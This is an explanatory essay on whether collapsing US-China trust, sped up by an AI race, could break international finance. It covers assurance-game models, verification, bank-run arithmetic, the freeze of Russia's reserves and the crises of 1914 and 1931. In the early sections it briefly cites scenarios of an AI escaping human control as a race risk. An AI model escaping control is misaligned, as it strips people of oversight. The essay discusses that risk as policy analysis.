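# Trust Collapse Between Major Powers and the Case for an International Bargain over Advanced AI

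## What is the argument, and what does trust between rival states mean?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and each government has reason to worry about how the other will use it. Some historians, strategists and diplomats want the two to negotiate limits on the most advanced systems instead of racing to build them first. One argument for such a bargain is that banks, markets and public institutions work largely because people expect them to keep working, and part of that expectation concerns how rival powers will behave. If the powers came to assume the worst of each other, finance could fail, followed by institutions. Advanced AI makes that loss of trust more likely, its proponents say, so the powers should negotiate an agreement on it.

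A bargain here is a negotiated exchange in which each side accepts limits or makes payments in return for something it values. It would depend on verification, the methods each side uses to check that the other is keeping the agreement. Confidence-building measures would support it. These are limited steps, such as a hotline or advance notice of a test, that make the sides less likely to misread each other without limiting what either can build.

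The argument concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think change on that scale is possible. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half of whom gave at least even odds that technology would be advancing over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production before they change an economy. Superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost every task, is the extreme case. Developers train and run all such systems on compute, meaning processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres.

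### The chain of claims

Laid out in order, the argument makes five claims.

1. Finance and institutions depend on expectations, including expectations about what rival powers will do.
2. Hostility between major powers removes the backstops, such as emergency lending and joint crisis management, that keep a panic from spreading. A financial failure could then grow into societal breakdown: a lasting loss of basic functions such as payments, food supply, public order and law, and not merely a recession or a change of government.
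3. Advanced AI speeds up the loss of trust between the powers.
4. A race to build it first makes that loss worse.
5. A negotiated bargain could stop the process.

Any of these can be false while the others are true, and different evidence bears on each. Financial history is the best guide to expectations and backstops. For example, Brookings' *Global economic governance* recalls the economist Charles Kindleberger's account of the 1930s, in which British power was declining, the United States would not take over the leadership of the world economy, and the lack of a leader contributed to the Great Depression. That account concerns absent leadership, so showing that open hostility does similar damage would require separate evidence.

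The claims about AI are largely forecasts. The argument is also weaker because it depends on several claims being true together. Someone who gave each of the first four claims a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all four together only about a 24 per cent chance. The claim about a bargain can still hold if the financial claims are wrong, since AI might start a war or escape human control whatever happens to the banks.

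The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, comes close to making the whole argument. He describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. He calls China's fear of American AI rational, and warns that Beijing might move against Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most sophisticated chips, before its position gets worse. He proposes détente through AI arms control. He also worries about an all-out cyberattack on the payments system, which he thinks would quickly bring chaos to the United States, and about a crash in AI shares. But lost trust between governments does not cause the financial damage in either case.

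Other writers defend parts of the chain. Rendall and colleagues list falling behind a rival, war, and loss of control over the AI itself as dangers of the race, but not financial collapse. In *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, written with help from the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie, Thomas Friedman warns that mistrust of goods that contain AI could choke trade.

Doubters dispute different steps in the argument. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports a prevailing assumption that cooperation with Beijing on the risks of the most advanced AI is impossible. She also suspects that American companies feel the most pressure from one another. If so, much of the race would continue even after a deal between governments. Ferguson reports that the AI company Anthropic argued in May 2026 for tighter controls on China's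 access to chips, in order to lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Michael Mazarr questions whether there is an emergency. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, with no single moment at which one side wins total victory. If he is right, there is less reason to fear a sudden defeat, although he grants that perceptions will matter at least as much as reality. He also thinks there is too little trust between the two countries for promises alone to solve the problem. He would use pledges of restraint as a base for confidence-building measures and put most of the effort into making American society hard to disrupt.

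### What trust means here

Political scientist Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* defines trust in a way that fits rival states, as one state's belief that another would rather cooperate than exploit its cooperation. E-International Relations' *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?* quotes Kydd's description of a trustworthy state as "willing to reciprocate cooperation" and an untrustworthy one as a state that "prefers to exploit one's cooperation". Trust in this sense does not require friendship or shared values. It is an estimate of probability, so it comes in degrees and can be too high or too low. A trust collapse is a fast, self-reinforcing fall in that estimate, after which each side acts on worst-case assumptions about the other.

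Kydd argues that most Cold War mistrust was justified because the Soviet Union was not trustworthy. He also argues that states which strongly mistrust each other can still reassure each other and cooperate if they are in fact trustworthy. This condition matters a great deal for AI, because if Washington or Beijing actually prefers dominance to joint restraint, better communication will only make that preference clearer.

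Trust between states is different from citizens' trust in their own institutions. The British Council's *Trust in international relations, public diplomacy and soft power* distinguishes social, political and international trust. Deposit insurance may calm depositors who have stopped trusting their bank, but it doesn't change Beijing's beliefs about Washington. Similarly, a poll that finds falling confidence in government is not evidence that trust between governments has collapsed.

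Reliance on checks is different because a state can rely on a check while thinking badly of the party it is checking. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would halt the premature development of superintelligence. Verification is a key part of the agreement because the parties do not trust each other.

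Some people would drop trust from the discussion. According to E-International Relations, Ehud Barak, the former Israeli prime minister, holds that leaders defend their states' interests and that agreements should be built on those interests. Thomas Greminger, who heads the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues more mildly in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that a shared perception of threat may be enough to get even strategic rivals to negotiate. Kydd holds that cooperation still requires some trust. The amount depends on the stakes, as a small calculation shows.

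### A worked example

Suppose two states each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to hold back from building a dangerous AI system or race to build it. The table gives the payoffs to one state, and the other has the same payoffs.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 1 |

This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers joint restraint to any other outcome but will race if it expects the other to race. Rousseau described the same problem in 1755 using two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though either can catch a less valuable hare alone.

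Let p be the chance that the other side holds back. Holding back is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p. Holding back is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 1 + 2p, which means p ≥ 1/2.

If exploitation is a disaster, the state that holds back while its rival races gets −4 instead of 0, perhaps because the rival's AI leaves it defenceless. Holding back is now worth 4p − 4(1 − p), or 8p − 4, and the required chance that the rival holds back rises to 5/6. Nobody's intentions have changed, and joint restraint is worth as much as before. Yet a government that puts p at 70 per cent would hold back in the first case and race in the second. Powerful AI could therefore wreck cooperation even if trust stayed the same, by making misplaced trust more dangerous.

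Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, give a general condition for peace. They set the payoff from peace at 1 and from conflict at 0, and write g for the payoff from aggression against a peaceful opponent and l for the peaceful side's loss. Some opponents are "bad types", who are always aggressive. Peace is possible only if each side puts the chance of facing a bad type at or below (1 − g)/(1 − g + l). The worked example has g = 2/3 and l = 1/3 on this scale, which gives a limit of 1/2. Lowering the victim's payoff to −4 on the example's original scale raises l to 5/3 and cuts the limit to 1/6.

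Their analysis also shows why trust has to be mutual. If A is sure of B's good intentions but B suspects A, B will race, and A will foresee this and race too. The chance that a rival holds back can therefore fall well below the level of trust, because a state that would prefer to cooperate may still race out of fear. A fall in trust can thus begin in one state and reinforce itself. Even high trust only makes restraint possible, because two states that trust each other can still race if each expects the other to.

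Acemoglu and Wolitzky define mistrust as uncertainty about a rival's preferences or capabilities. They distinguish it from misperception, which is imperfect observation of what the rival does, and from misunderstanding, which is uncertainty about what the rival has seen or how far it now trusts. When two well-meaning states face the same choice repeatedly, they eventually learn to cooperate if both know when one has misread a peaceful act, but conflict can become permanent if the misreadings stay private. Kydd had concluded from a one-shot model that tragic spirals, in which well-meaning states end up in conflict, make up a small share of observed conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that with repeated play these spirals can stay fairly likely even when misperception becomes very rare. A hotline addresses the problem of private misreadings by letting a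 government find out that its rival has misread it, without changing either side's payoffs.

This argument assumes that each side prefers joint restraint to any other outcome. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) defends that assumption for superintelligence because a race could end in war, loss of control or a seizure of power at home. Its illustrative payoffs are 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a joint race and 0 for restraining while the other side races. With those numbers, restraint is the better choice whenever p, the chance that the other side restrains, is above 1/9. The paper also shows how fear can lead a government to race even when it sees the danger. Suppose Washington sees a 10 per cent chance that its own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America abstains. If it thinks Chinese dominance would be as bad as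 loss of control, it builds. If the chance of China building fell below 10 per cent, the same government would hold back.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead models the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. In that model, a state's security is its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so any pause for safety that slows it down leaves it worse off. Raising the payoff for racing while the rival holds back from 3 to 5 turns the worked example into a prisoner's dilemma too, and then no amount of trust makes restraint the better choice. States also face a commitment problem, because a state that prefers restraint today cannot bind itself not to use greater power tomorrow.

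### How verification lowers the trust required

Verification works by reducing how much a state loses if its rival cheats, even though the rival is no more trustworthy than before. If inspectors catch a secret race early, the state that held back can restart its own programme and lose months instead of everything. If this raises its payoff from −4 to 0, the required chance that the rival will also hold back drops from 5/6 to 1/2. If detection is quick enough to raise the payoff to 0.5, a chance of 1/3 is enough.

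Early detection should also reduce what a cheater gains. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a simple model in which an agreement is most stable when defecting first adds the least to a party's chance of winning the race.

Detection helps only if the victim has time to respond. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), verification slows the race while both sides are far from the goal but speeds it up near the end, because a state that sees its rival about to win may deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. The paper suggests pairing verification with some way of sharing the prize. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), inspections must also cost a country no more than it gains from cooperation, which is the difference between what it gets from joint restraint and what it gets from a contested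 race. In the worked example that difference is 3, so a state that had to pay more than 3 for inspections would do better to race.

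## How can mistrust between states break the financial system?

A bank's depositors play something like the assurance game, but with many players. They all do best if everyone leaves their money in the bank, but anyone who expects the others to withdraw should try to withdraw first. A bank with good assets can therefore fail simply because its depositors expect it to. The claim that mistrust between states could wreck international finance applies this reasoning to governments and central banks, but the reasoning fits some parts of the financial system much better than others.

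### A bank run in numbers

The standard model of a bank run dates from 1983 and reappeared in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 2000). A run is one of the model's multiple equilibria, which are outcomes in which everyone is making the best choice given what the others do. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) works through an example with 100 depositors.

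Each of 100 depositors puts 1 into a bank. The bank buys an asset that is worth 1 per unit if liquidated early and 2 if held. Twenty-five of the depositors will need their money early, but nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank promises 1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and 1.813 to anyone who waits, while people who held the asset themselves would get 1 or 2. Cautious people prefer the bank's offer because it pays more when they are short of money. If spending an amount c gives a person satisfaction of 1 − 1/c, the deposit gives an average satisfaction of 0.391 and the asset 0.375.

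The bank can keep its promises as long as only the 25 withdraw early. Paying them uses up 25 × 1.28 = 32 units of the asset. The other 68 units grow to 136, which is 1.813 for each of the 75 people who waited. But every extra early withdrawal leaves less for those who wait. If a share f of the depositors withdraws early, each of the others gets

2(1 − 1.28f) / (1 − f)

| Early withdrawals | Payment to each depositor who waits |
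|---|---|
| 25 | 1.81 |
| 50 | 1.44 |
| 56 | 1.29 |
| 57 | 1.26 |
| 70 | 0.69 |
| 79 or more | 0 |

A depositor who doesn't need the money yet can take 1.28 now, so waiting makes sense only if it will pay at least that much. The two amounts are equal when f = 0.5625. Once depositors expect more than about 56 per cent to withdraw, they should all withdraw, and the bank runs out of assets before it has paid the 79th person in full. The bank was solvent in the sense that its asset would have covered every promise if the patient depositors had waited.

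The example also shows that mild worry does not start a bank run. Expected withdrawals have to jump from 25 per cent to over 56 per cent, and Diamond argues that this happens only when nearly all depositors see something and believe the others have seen it too. A newspaper story can cause the jump even if many readers know it is wrong, because they may expect other people to act on it.

Diamond describes several ways to stop a run. The bank can announce that it will pay no more than 25 early withdrawals. The remaining depositors are then sure of their 1.813 and have no reason to withdraw early. A government can insure the deposits, and depositors believe the promise because the government can raise taxes to pay for it. A central bank can lend to the bank, but it decides case by case, so depositors have to guess whether help will come.

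### From depositors to states

States and their banks rely on promises from other states in much the same way. Foreign reserves are the best-known example, and the table lists three others.

| Promise | What it provides | How a rival can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign reserves | Assets that a central bank holds abroad or in foreign currency to pay for imports and defend its own currency | The government with authority over the institution holding the assets forbids sales and transfers |
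| Payment messaging | A shared network, above all the Belgian cooperative SWIFT, over which banks send each other payment instructions | Governments order the network to disconnect a country's banks |
| Correspondent banking | An account at a foreign bank, through which a bank makes payments abroad | The foreign bank closes the account, often for fear of penalties from its own government |
| Central-bank swap lines | A loan of one central bank's currency in exchange for another's, which the two reverse later | The lender refuses to open or renew the line |

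The logic of a run applies best to commercial banks that borrow in a foreign currency. Suppose a bank outside the United States has borrowed dollars for three months and lent them for ten years. It has the same mismatch as Diamond's bank, and its own central bank cannot print dollars to rescue it. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, used swap lines to address this problem in 2008. It has since kept standing lines with Canada, Japan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the euro area, but not with China. In a dollar panic, lenders to a Chinese bank would have to judge whether the United States would help. If trust between the two governments had fallen, they might pull out even though the bank's loans were as good as before.

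The analogy is weaker for reserves. Diamond's bank owes a fixed sum to whoever arrives first, so latecomers get nothing. The United States makes no such promise to its bondholders. They can sell at the market price or wait for repayment in dollars, which the United States can always create. Heavy selling would lower the price, but a lower price attracts buyers and gives the remaining holders a reason to keep their bonds.

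The dollar was vulnerable to runs when it was convertible into gold. An essay from the Cato Institute cites Barrie Wigmore's argument that the American banking panic of 1933 was really a run on the dollar. People withdrew money from banks they thought sound because they expected Franklin Roosevelt to devalue the dollar and wanted gold before he did. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York ran short of gold and urged the government to close the banks. Foreign governments lost the right to exchange dollars for gold in 1971, so this kind of run on the dollar can't happen now.

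A freeze also differs from a bank failure in whom it hurts. A failed bank costs every depositor who came too late, whereas a government can freeze a rival's reserves and leave its friends' money alone. Japan's finance ministry may learn almost nothing about the safety of its own dollars from what happens to Russia's, while China's central bank may learn a great deal. Each holder is mainly judging whether it can trust the issuing state to treat it well, and what other holders will do matters less than in a bank run.

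States are worse off than depositors in one respect, because no world government can raise taxes to insure their reserves. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, but the United States alone has enough votes to block its most important decisions.

### Chokepoints and surveillance

Some states can break these promises far more easily than others because they have authority over the hubs that payments pass through. Banks join the payment network that most other banks already use, so traffic collects at a few hubs. *Weaponized interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that a state with authority over a hub can watch the traffic for valuable information (the "panopticon effect") or cut an adversary off (the "chokepoint effect"). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, adds that the purpose is to gain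 a bargaining advantage over others in the network.

Even when a hub is in a friendly country, a state can exploit it only if it has legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions able to use that jurisdiction. Farrell and Newman test this idea on SWIFT and the internet, two cases in which American jurisdiction and institutions differed. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to get SWIFT's records and trace terrorist funds. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. Two case studies can show that the mechanism exists, but not how often it works or how much states can use it before banks build a way around it.

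A government that controls a hub can cut others off only if the system works and others want to use it. This gives the government a strong reason not to frighten everyone away, which limits how far it will go in ordinary times. In finance, the United States and Europe can do far more to China this way than China can do to them. If mistrust grows, the first result will probably be that potential targets leave quietly, while American allies may stay.

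### The freeze of Russia's reserves

Within days of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their partners froze the reserves that Russia's central bank kept with them. Firestone (2026), in *Belgium’s ‘Golden Goose’ Is Keeping Billions From Ukraine*, puts the total at $300 billion. As in Diamond's example, the assets were sound. Russia still owned them but could no longer sell or move them.

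The freeze did not bring down Russia's banks. Russians withdrew large amounts of cash in the first days and the rouble fell sharply. The central bank more than doubled its main interest rate, to 20 per cent, lent to the banks and restricted transfers abroad. The panic passed within weeks, helped by high earnings from oil and gas. A state that loses access to its foreign reserves can evidently still stop a run on deposits in its own currency, although banks with large dollar debts would be harder to save.

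Most of the frozen Russian money was in the EU, which held about €210 billion according to The Kyiv Independent's *EU indefinitely freezes Russian assets, moving closer to financial lifeline for Ukraine* (2025). The largest share is at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for other financial institutions. Until late 2025, all 27 member states had to renew the freeze every six months, so a single government could have ended it. Kreilinger (2025), in *Article 122 TFEU*, explains that the EU removed this veto on 12 December 2025 by adopting Regulation 2025/2600 under a treaty article meant for economic emergencies, which requires only a qualified majority. Before the EU releases the money, Russia must end the war and provide reparations to Ukraine, and its actions must no longer pose a serious economic risk to the EU. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the assets would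 stay blocked even if the EU ended its sanctions on sectors of the Russian economy.

Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta said that the method should not become a precedent, Kreilinger reports, and Hungary's leader, Viktor Orbán, called it unlawful. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the permanent freeze is foreign policy under an economic label and exceeds the powers the EU relied on. Whichever side is right, central banks elsewhere can see that the EU changed the rules for releasing a foreign state's reserves nearly four years after freezing them, over the objections of some of its own members.

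European governments have been much slower to spend the money than they were to freeze it. Belgium feared that it would face huge claims without enough help from other member states. Late in 2025 the member states shelved the question of spending it and agreed on a more conventional €90 billion loan to Ukraine, according to The Brussels Times' *EU* (2026), though Verfassungsblog says the frozen assets also secure that loan. Earnings on the assets underwrite an earlier European loan, according to Zoria's *Belgium points Ukraine to next year's European loan* (2026). Firestone argues that cash generated by the sanctions does not belong to Russia, and that the only legal way to take the rest is as payment of reparations.

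EU foreign ministers revived the idea of using the principal in a letter in August 2026. Blackburn's *EU foreign ministers renew prospect of Russian asset seizure* (2026) reports that they accepted that no member state should carry undue financial risk. In September the European Commission, the EU's executive, resumed work on the options, and The Insider's *EU renews work on plan to use frozen €200 billion* (2026) describes one that would move the assets into a separate entity. Russia's central bank challenged the EU regulation that stops it from recovering €200 billion from Euroclear, according to the state outlet Sputnik's *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026).

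In November the EU's ambassador to Ukraine said that Russia's frozen assets would stay out of the talks on the EU's 2028 to 2034 budget. *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table* (Shandra, 2026) reports that the Commission proposed another €45 billion loan the same day. Nearly five years after the freeze, with the war going on and Ukraine short of money, the EU had still not taken the principal. That gives other central banks some reassurance, but not much if they expect their countries to be on the opposite side of a war from the EU.

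### How other central banks responded

The dollar's share of the world's reserves has fallen slowly, which suggests that the freeze did not start a run. The share was roughly 59 per cent at the end of 2021. EconoTimes' *Dollar’s Reserve Share Slips to 56.70% as Central Banks Expect More Gold* (2026) cites IMF figures that put it at 56.70 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Total foreign-exchange reserves were $13.22 trillion, so central banks still held about $7.5 trillion in dollars.

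The dollar's share of foreign reserves had been 57.18 per cent a quarter earlier. Central Banking's *Dollar’s share of foreign reserves fell slightly in Q2* (2026) attributes the drop to a rise in euro holdings. The Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Доля евро в резервах мировых центробанков выросла до 20,6%* (2026) reports that the euro's share reached 20.6 per cent, its highest since 2014.

Movements this small may not reflect any decision by a central bank. The IMF converts all reserves into dollars to calculate each currency's share. When the dollar weakens, euro holdings are worth more in dollars and the dollar's share falls, even if no central bank has sold any. *Dollar's Share of Reserves Held Steady in Second Quarter* (Kwende, Nephew and Sánchez-Muñoz, 2025) found that exchange rates explained nearly all of a fall in the dollar's share in the second quarter of 2025. The share rose from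 56.4 to 57.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, according to Econbrowser's *US Dollar Reserves, US-Iran War +1 Month* (2026). Exchange rates may explain part of that rise too, but the figures show no flight from the dollar that quarter.

Gold, which the IMF's currency shares leave out, gives clearer signs of mistrust, because a central bank that keeps gold in its own vault doesn't depend on any foreign government's promise. According to the World Gold Council, an industry body, central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes in each year from 2022 to 2024, about twice the annual average of the previous decade.

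Arslanalp, Eichengreen and Simpson-Bell (2023), in *Gold as International Reserves*, looked at whether sanctions push central banks towards gold. They identified 14 countries, all emerging markets, that had bought gold and raised its share of their reserves by at least five percentage points over two decades. When the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU and Japan imposed financial sanctions, gold's share of reserves tended to rise. There was some evidence that the effect was larger when these governments acted together. This makes sense because a country under American sanctions alone can move its money into euros or yen, but joint sanctions, such as the 2022 freeze, leave it few currencies to choose from. The study's evidence is a correlation, mostly from before 2022, and central banks also buy gold when other assets pay little or the economy looks unsafe.

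Surveys suggest that the shift will continue slowly. Of the 76 central banks that answered the World Gold Council's 2026 survey, 89 per cent expected global official gold holdings to grow over the next year, and 74 per cent expected the dollar's share of global reserves to be lower in five years, EconoTimes reports. For their own reserves, 32 per cent of reserve managers were considering more gold, 16 per cent more euros and 5 per cent more dollars, according to La Tribune's *Les banques centrales accélèrent leur diversification du dollar vers l’or et l’euro* (2026). Hinge (2026), in *Working group minutes*, calls the mood a "cautious exit" from the dollar, with central banks looking at gold, shares and emerging-market assets.

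### Why a run on the dollar is unlikely

A central bank that distrusts the United States may still have no better place to keep its reserves. It needs assets that it can sell in large amounts during a crisis, and no other market is as deep as the one for American government bonds. The euro is the closest alternative, but the euro area took part in the 2022 freeze, so switching to euros gives little protection against another joint freeze. China restricts the movement of capital across its borders, and the yuan makes up only about 2 per cent of global foreign exchange reserves. Gold pays no interest, its price swings, and it is slow and awkward to exchange for imports in an emergency.

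Large holders of American bonds would also hurt themselves by selling. If a central bank with $1,000 billion in these bonds sells $100 billion of them and pushes the price down by 5 per cent, it loses $45 billion on the bonds it still holds and gets a poor price for some of those it sold. If it then converts the proceeds into its own currency, that currency rises and the country's exporters suffer.

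This argument works well for a holder worried about returns, but less well for one worried about a freeze, which could cost it everything. If selling the whole stock meant accepting prices 10 per cent lower on average, and a freeze meant a total loss, a central bank that only wants to preserve its money should sell once it puts the chance of a freeze above 10 per cent. Beijing might easily reach that figure if it expected a war over Taiwan. Self-interest therefore restrains holders in normal times but could fail to do so during a trust collapse, when restraint would matter most. Even then, this reasoning implies that one very large holder would sell, and the others would follow only if they feared a freeze or a lasting fall in price.

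Gradual diversification differs from a run because those who move early gain little over those who move late, so one central bank's purchase of gold doesn't force the next to hurry. The dollar has been through a longer decline than the present one. Its share of reserves peaked in 1977, fell below 50 per cent in 1990 and later recovered as inflation eased and the American economy improved, according to Wolf Street's *Status of US Dollar as Global Reserve Currency* (2026). Other central banks lost confidence in the dollar during those years, but the international financial system kept working.

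Brad Setser and Alex Etra doubt that countries are leaving the dollar. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026), they argue that governments have been building up dollars in places that the IMF's reserve data don't cover, while the world's official dollar reserves have hardly changed in ten years. China's banks report $3.3 trillion in gross foreign assets. China's currency regulator says about 70 per cent of the commercial banks' offshore foreign-currency assets are in dollars, compared with 55 per cent of the country's official reserves in 2019, the last year China disclosed that share. Japan's public pension fund had about $400 billion abroad in 2014 and about $1 trillion in early 2026.

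Sales can also have ordinary causes. Japan sold nearly $100 billion of its reserves in the summer of 2026, and it sometimes makes such sales to stop the yen from weakening.

These figures are strong evidence that 2022 did not start a run on the dollar. China's reserve managers did react in one way, by moving reserves from American custodians to European ones. That makes the holdings harder for Washington to see, but governments that joined the last freeze can still reach them.

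China's state banks are more vulnerable, because they owe dollars as well as own them. Its two policy banks, which finance projects abroad, have nearly $1 trillion in foreign assets, according to estimates cited in the Council on Foreign Relations article. Loans for ports and power stations are hard to sell quickly. A bank that funds them with short-term dollar debt is exposed to a run, like Diamond's bank, and has no Federal Reserve swap line to supply it with dollars. A run set off by a crisis between Washington and Beijing would probably start with banks like these and their lenders. China's large official reserves could cover much of the outflow, unless the United States and Europe had frozen them.

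### What a slow separation would cost

Mistrust can also damage finance without any panic. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2023 estimated that two countries' bank lending to each other and holdings of each other's shares and bonds fall by about 15 per cent when tension between them rises by about as much as it did between the United States and China after 2016. Banks that lose foreign funding must pay more for funding elsewhere or lend less, and a country with fewer foreign investors bears more of its losses alone.

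Estimates of the wider cost depend heavily on how far the separation goes. The IMF paper *Geoeconomic Fragmentation and the Future of Multilateralism* (Aiyar et al., 2023) puts the long-run loss from trade barriers alone at 0.2 per cent of world output if the barriers are limited and economies adjust easily, and at up to 7 per cent if they are severe and adjustment is costly. Losses in some countries could reach 8 to 12 per cent if the blocs also stopped sharing technology.

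*Fragmentation in Global Trade* (Bolhuis, Chen and Kett, 2023), another IMF paper, shows how much the estimated loss depends on the assumptions. In the milder case, Russia stops trading with the United States and the EU, and China stops trading high-tech goods with them, while everyone else trades freely. World output falls by 0.3 per cent. In the harsher case, the world splits into one bloc around the United States and Europe and another around China and Russia, with no trade between them, and world output falls by 2.3 per cent. Low-income countries lose over 4 per cent because they depend more on importing and exporting commodities.

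These trade models compare economies that have had time to adjust. They leave out bank runs, defaults and emergency measures during the adjustment, so they may understate the damage from a sudden break. They describe a permanently poorer world in which banks still work, so even the 7 per cent figure is not an estimate of what a financial collapse would cost.

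## What happened to finance in past breakdowns between powers?

Panic spread through the world's main financial centres in 1914, 1931 and 2008. The great powers were about to fight in 1914, at peace but deeply suspicious of each other in 1931, and mostly willing to cooperate in 2008. To see how much those relations mattered, we can compare what people expected of rival powers in each crisis, what failed first, who stepped in, and how long recovery took.

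### 1914: the approach of war

Before the First World War, bills of exchange, which were short-term promises to pay for goods, financed much of the world's trade. *The Great War and the Bank of England as Market Maker* (Anson, Bholat and colleagues, 2019) explains how the London market in these bills worked. Suppose a merchant in Hamburg bought goods on three months' credit. For a fee, a London firm called an accepting house guaranteed the payment. The seller could then sell the bill immediately, for slightly less than face value, to a discount house, which paid with money borrowed from a commercial bank and repayable at short notice. After three months, the merchant sent the money to London and the accepting house paid the bill.

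War would stop the merchant from sending the money. The accepting house would still have to pay, but it could not pay for many clients at once. The discount houses would then own bad bills, and the banks would have lent against those bills.

Few people in the markets expected this in the weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June. The historian Roberts, who wrote *Saving the City* about the crisis, notes that diplomats had defused Balkan crises in each of the previous three summers. Expectations changed on 23 July, when Austria sent Serbia an ultimatum. On 27 July banks began calling in their loans to discount houses and stock-market firms. By 30 July the trade in bills had stopped. The London Stock Exchange closed the next day for the first time in its 117 years, four days before Britain declared war.

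The expectation of war was therefore enough to stop the markets. The lenders' fear was correct, unlike in a run on a sound bank. Eight accepting houses could get no money from the Continent and were ready to declare themselves insolvent, according to a review of the book in Spear's. London also put pressure on other markets by calling in money it had placed abroad. *The Crisis of 1914* gives this as the main reason the pound rose against the German, Russian, American and several other currencies between 24 and 27 July. About 50 countries had financial crises that summer.

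The Bank of England raised its interest rate from 3 to 10 per cent. A high rate would normally attract gold from abroad, but with war coming, few people would risk shipping it. Commercial banks hoarded their gold coins and gave customers banknotes, which the customers exchanged for gold at the Bank of England. The Bank's gold reserves fell by nearly two-thirds in the last days of July.

The government then kept the banks shut until 6 August, let debtors postpone their payments and issued small banknotes to replace gold coins. From 12 August the Bank of England, under a Treasury guarantee, bought almost any pre-war bill. By early September it owned £133 million of them, nearly 40 per cent of the market. It also lent about £74 million to the accepting houses, which did not have to repay it until a year after the war. Roberts puts total state support at about £200 million, or 9 per cent of GDP.

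No major bank failed. The government twice extended the moratorium on debts, because every setback on the battlefield revived fears of a run, and ended it on 4 November. Britain needed no foreign rescue because the rest of the world owed it money, an advantage that debtor countries lacked. As foreigners paid their debts, the Bank of England's gold reserve rose from £38 million before the crisis to a record £73 million in December.

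### 1931: a rescue with political conditions

In March 1931 Austria, a debtor country, announced a customs union with Germany. France and Czechoslovakia saw this as a step towards merging Austria and Germany. Gil Aguado (2001), in *The Creditanstalt Crisis of 1931*, shows how little trust was left. The Czechoslovak foreign minister threatened a trade war, and reports reached Vienna that French and Czechoslovak troops were preparing to occupy Austria. The reports were probably false, but Austrian officials took them seriously.

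Even so, mistrust did not bring down Creditanstalt, Austria's largest bank, that May. The country's big banks had lent heavily to industrial companies that did badly in the 1920s, and the economic historian Macher argues that these loans made the banks insolvent. Creditanstalt had also taken over a bankrupt competitor and hidden its own losses with false accounts. Some contemporaries blamed French withdrawals for its collapse, but Gil Aguado finds no evidence of this, and French banks had lent Creditanstalt very little.

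Hostility mattered once Austria needed foreign money. On 11 May the government announced a rescue of the Creditanstalt worth 160 million schillings, most of it public money, according to Global Financial Data's *The Collapse of the Creditanstalt Bank*. The bank's real losses were far larger. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money and then to exchange their schillings for foreign currency. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks had founded the year before, arranged a credit of 100 million schillings. French objections to the customs union delayed the credit until 29 May, and Austria had used it up by 5 June, according to the blog Credit Writedowns (2009).

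Austria could get a second BIS credit only if it first borrowed another 150 million schillings abroad for two or three years, according to EBSCO's *Credit-Anstalt Bank of Austria Fails*. Germany could not provide the money alone, and British lenders would take part only if a French bank led. In mid-June the French envoy in Vienna gave the Austrian government until eight that evening to renounce the customs union and put its finances under League of Nations control. Otherwise the French money would arrive too late to keep the banks open.

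Austria refused, and the Bank of England gave it a temporary credit of £4.5 million, as the Otago Daily Times' *Austrian Finances* (1931) reported. The Bank's governor, Montagu Norman, feared that if Austria suspended bank payments, its neighbours and probably Germany would soon do the same. The Austrian government fell despite the credit.

France may also have made the run worse. Gil Aguado found a memorandum in which the BIS representative in Vienna listed how much foreign currency each large bank was taking from the Austrian central bank. Two banks with French ties or sympathies were taking far more than the representative thought they needed. Gil Aguado concludes that France was deepening the crisis to make Austria depend on French help. The figures are good evidence of the withdrawals but weaker evidence that the French government ordered them, since frightened banks also hoard foreign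 currency without being told to.

By then Austria's leaders had decided to give up the customs union. The foreign minister told the British envoy on the morning of the ultimatum, but only in private. If France had known about the decision and believed it, it would have had less reason to hold up the loan.

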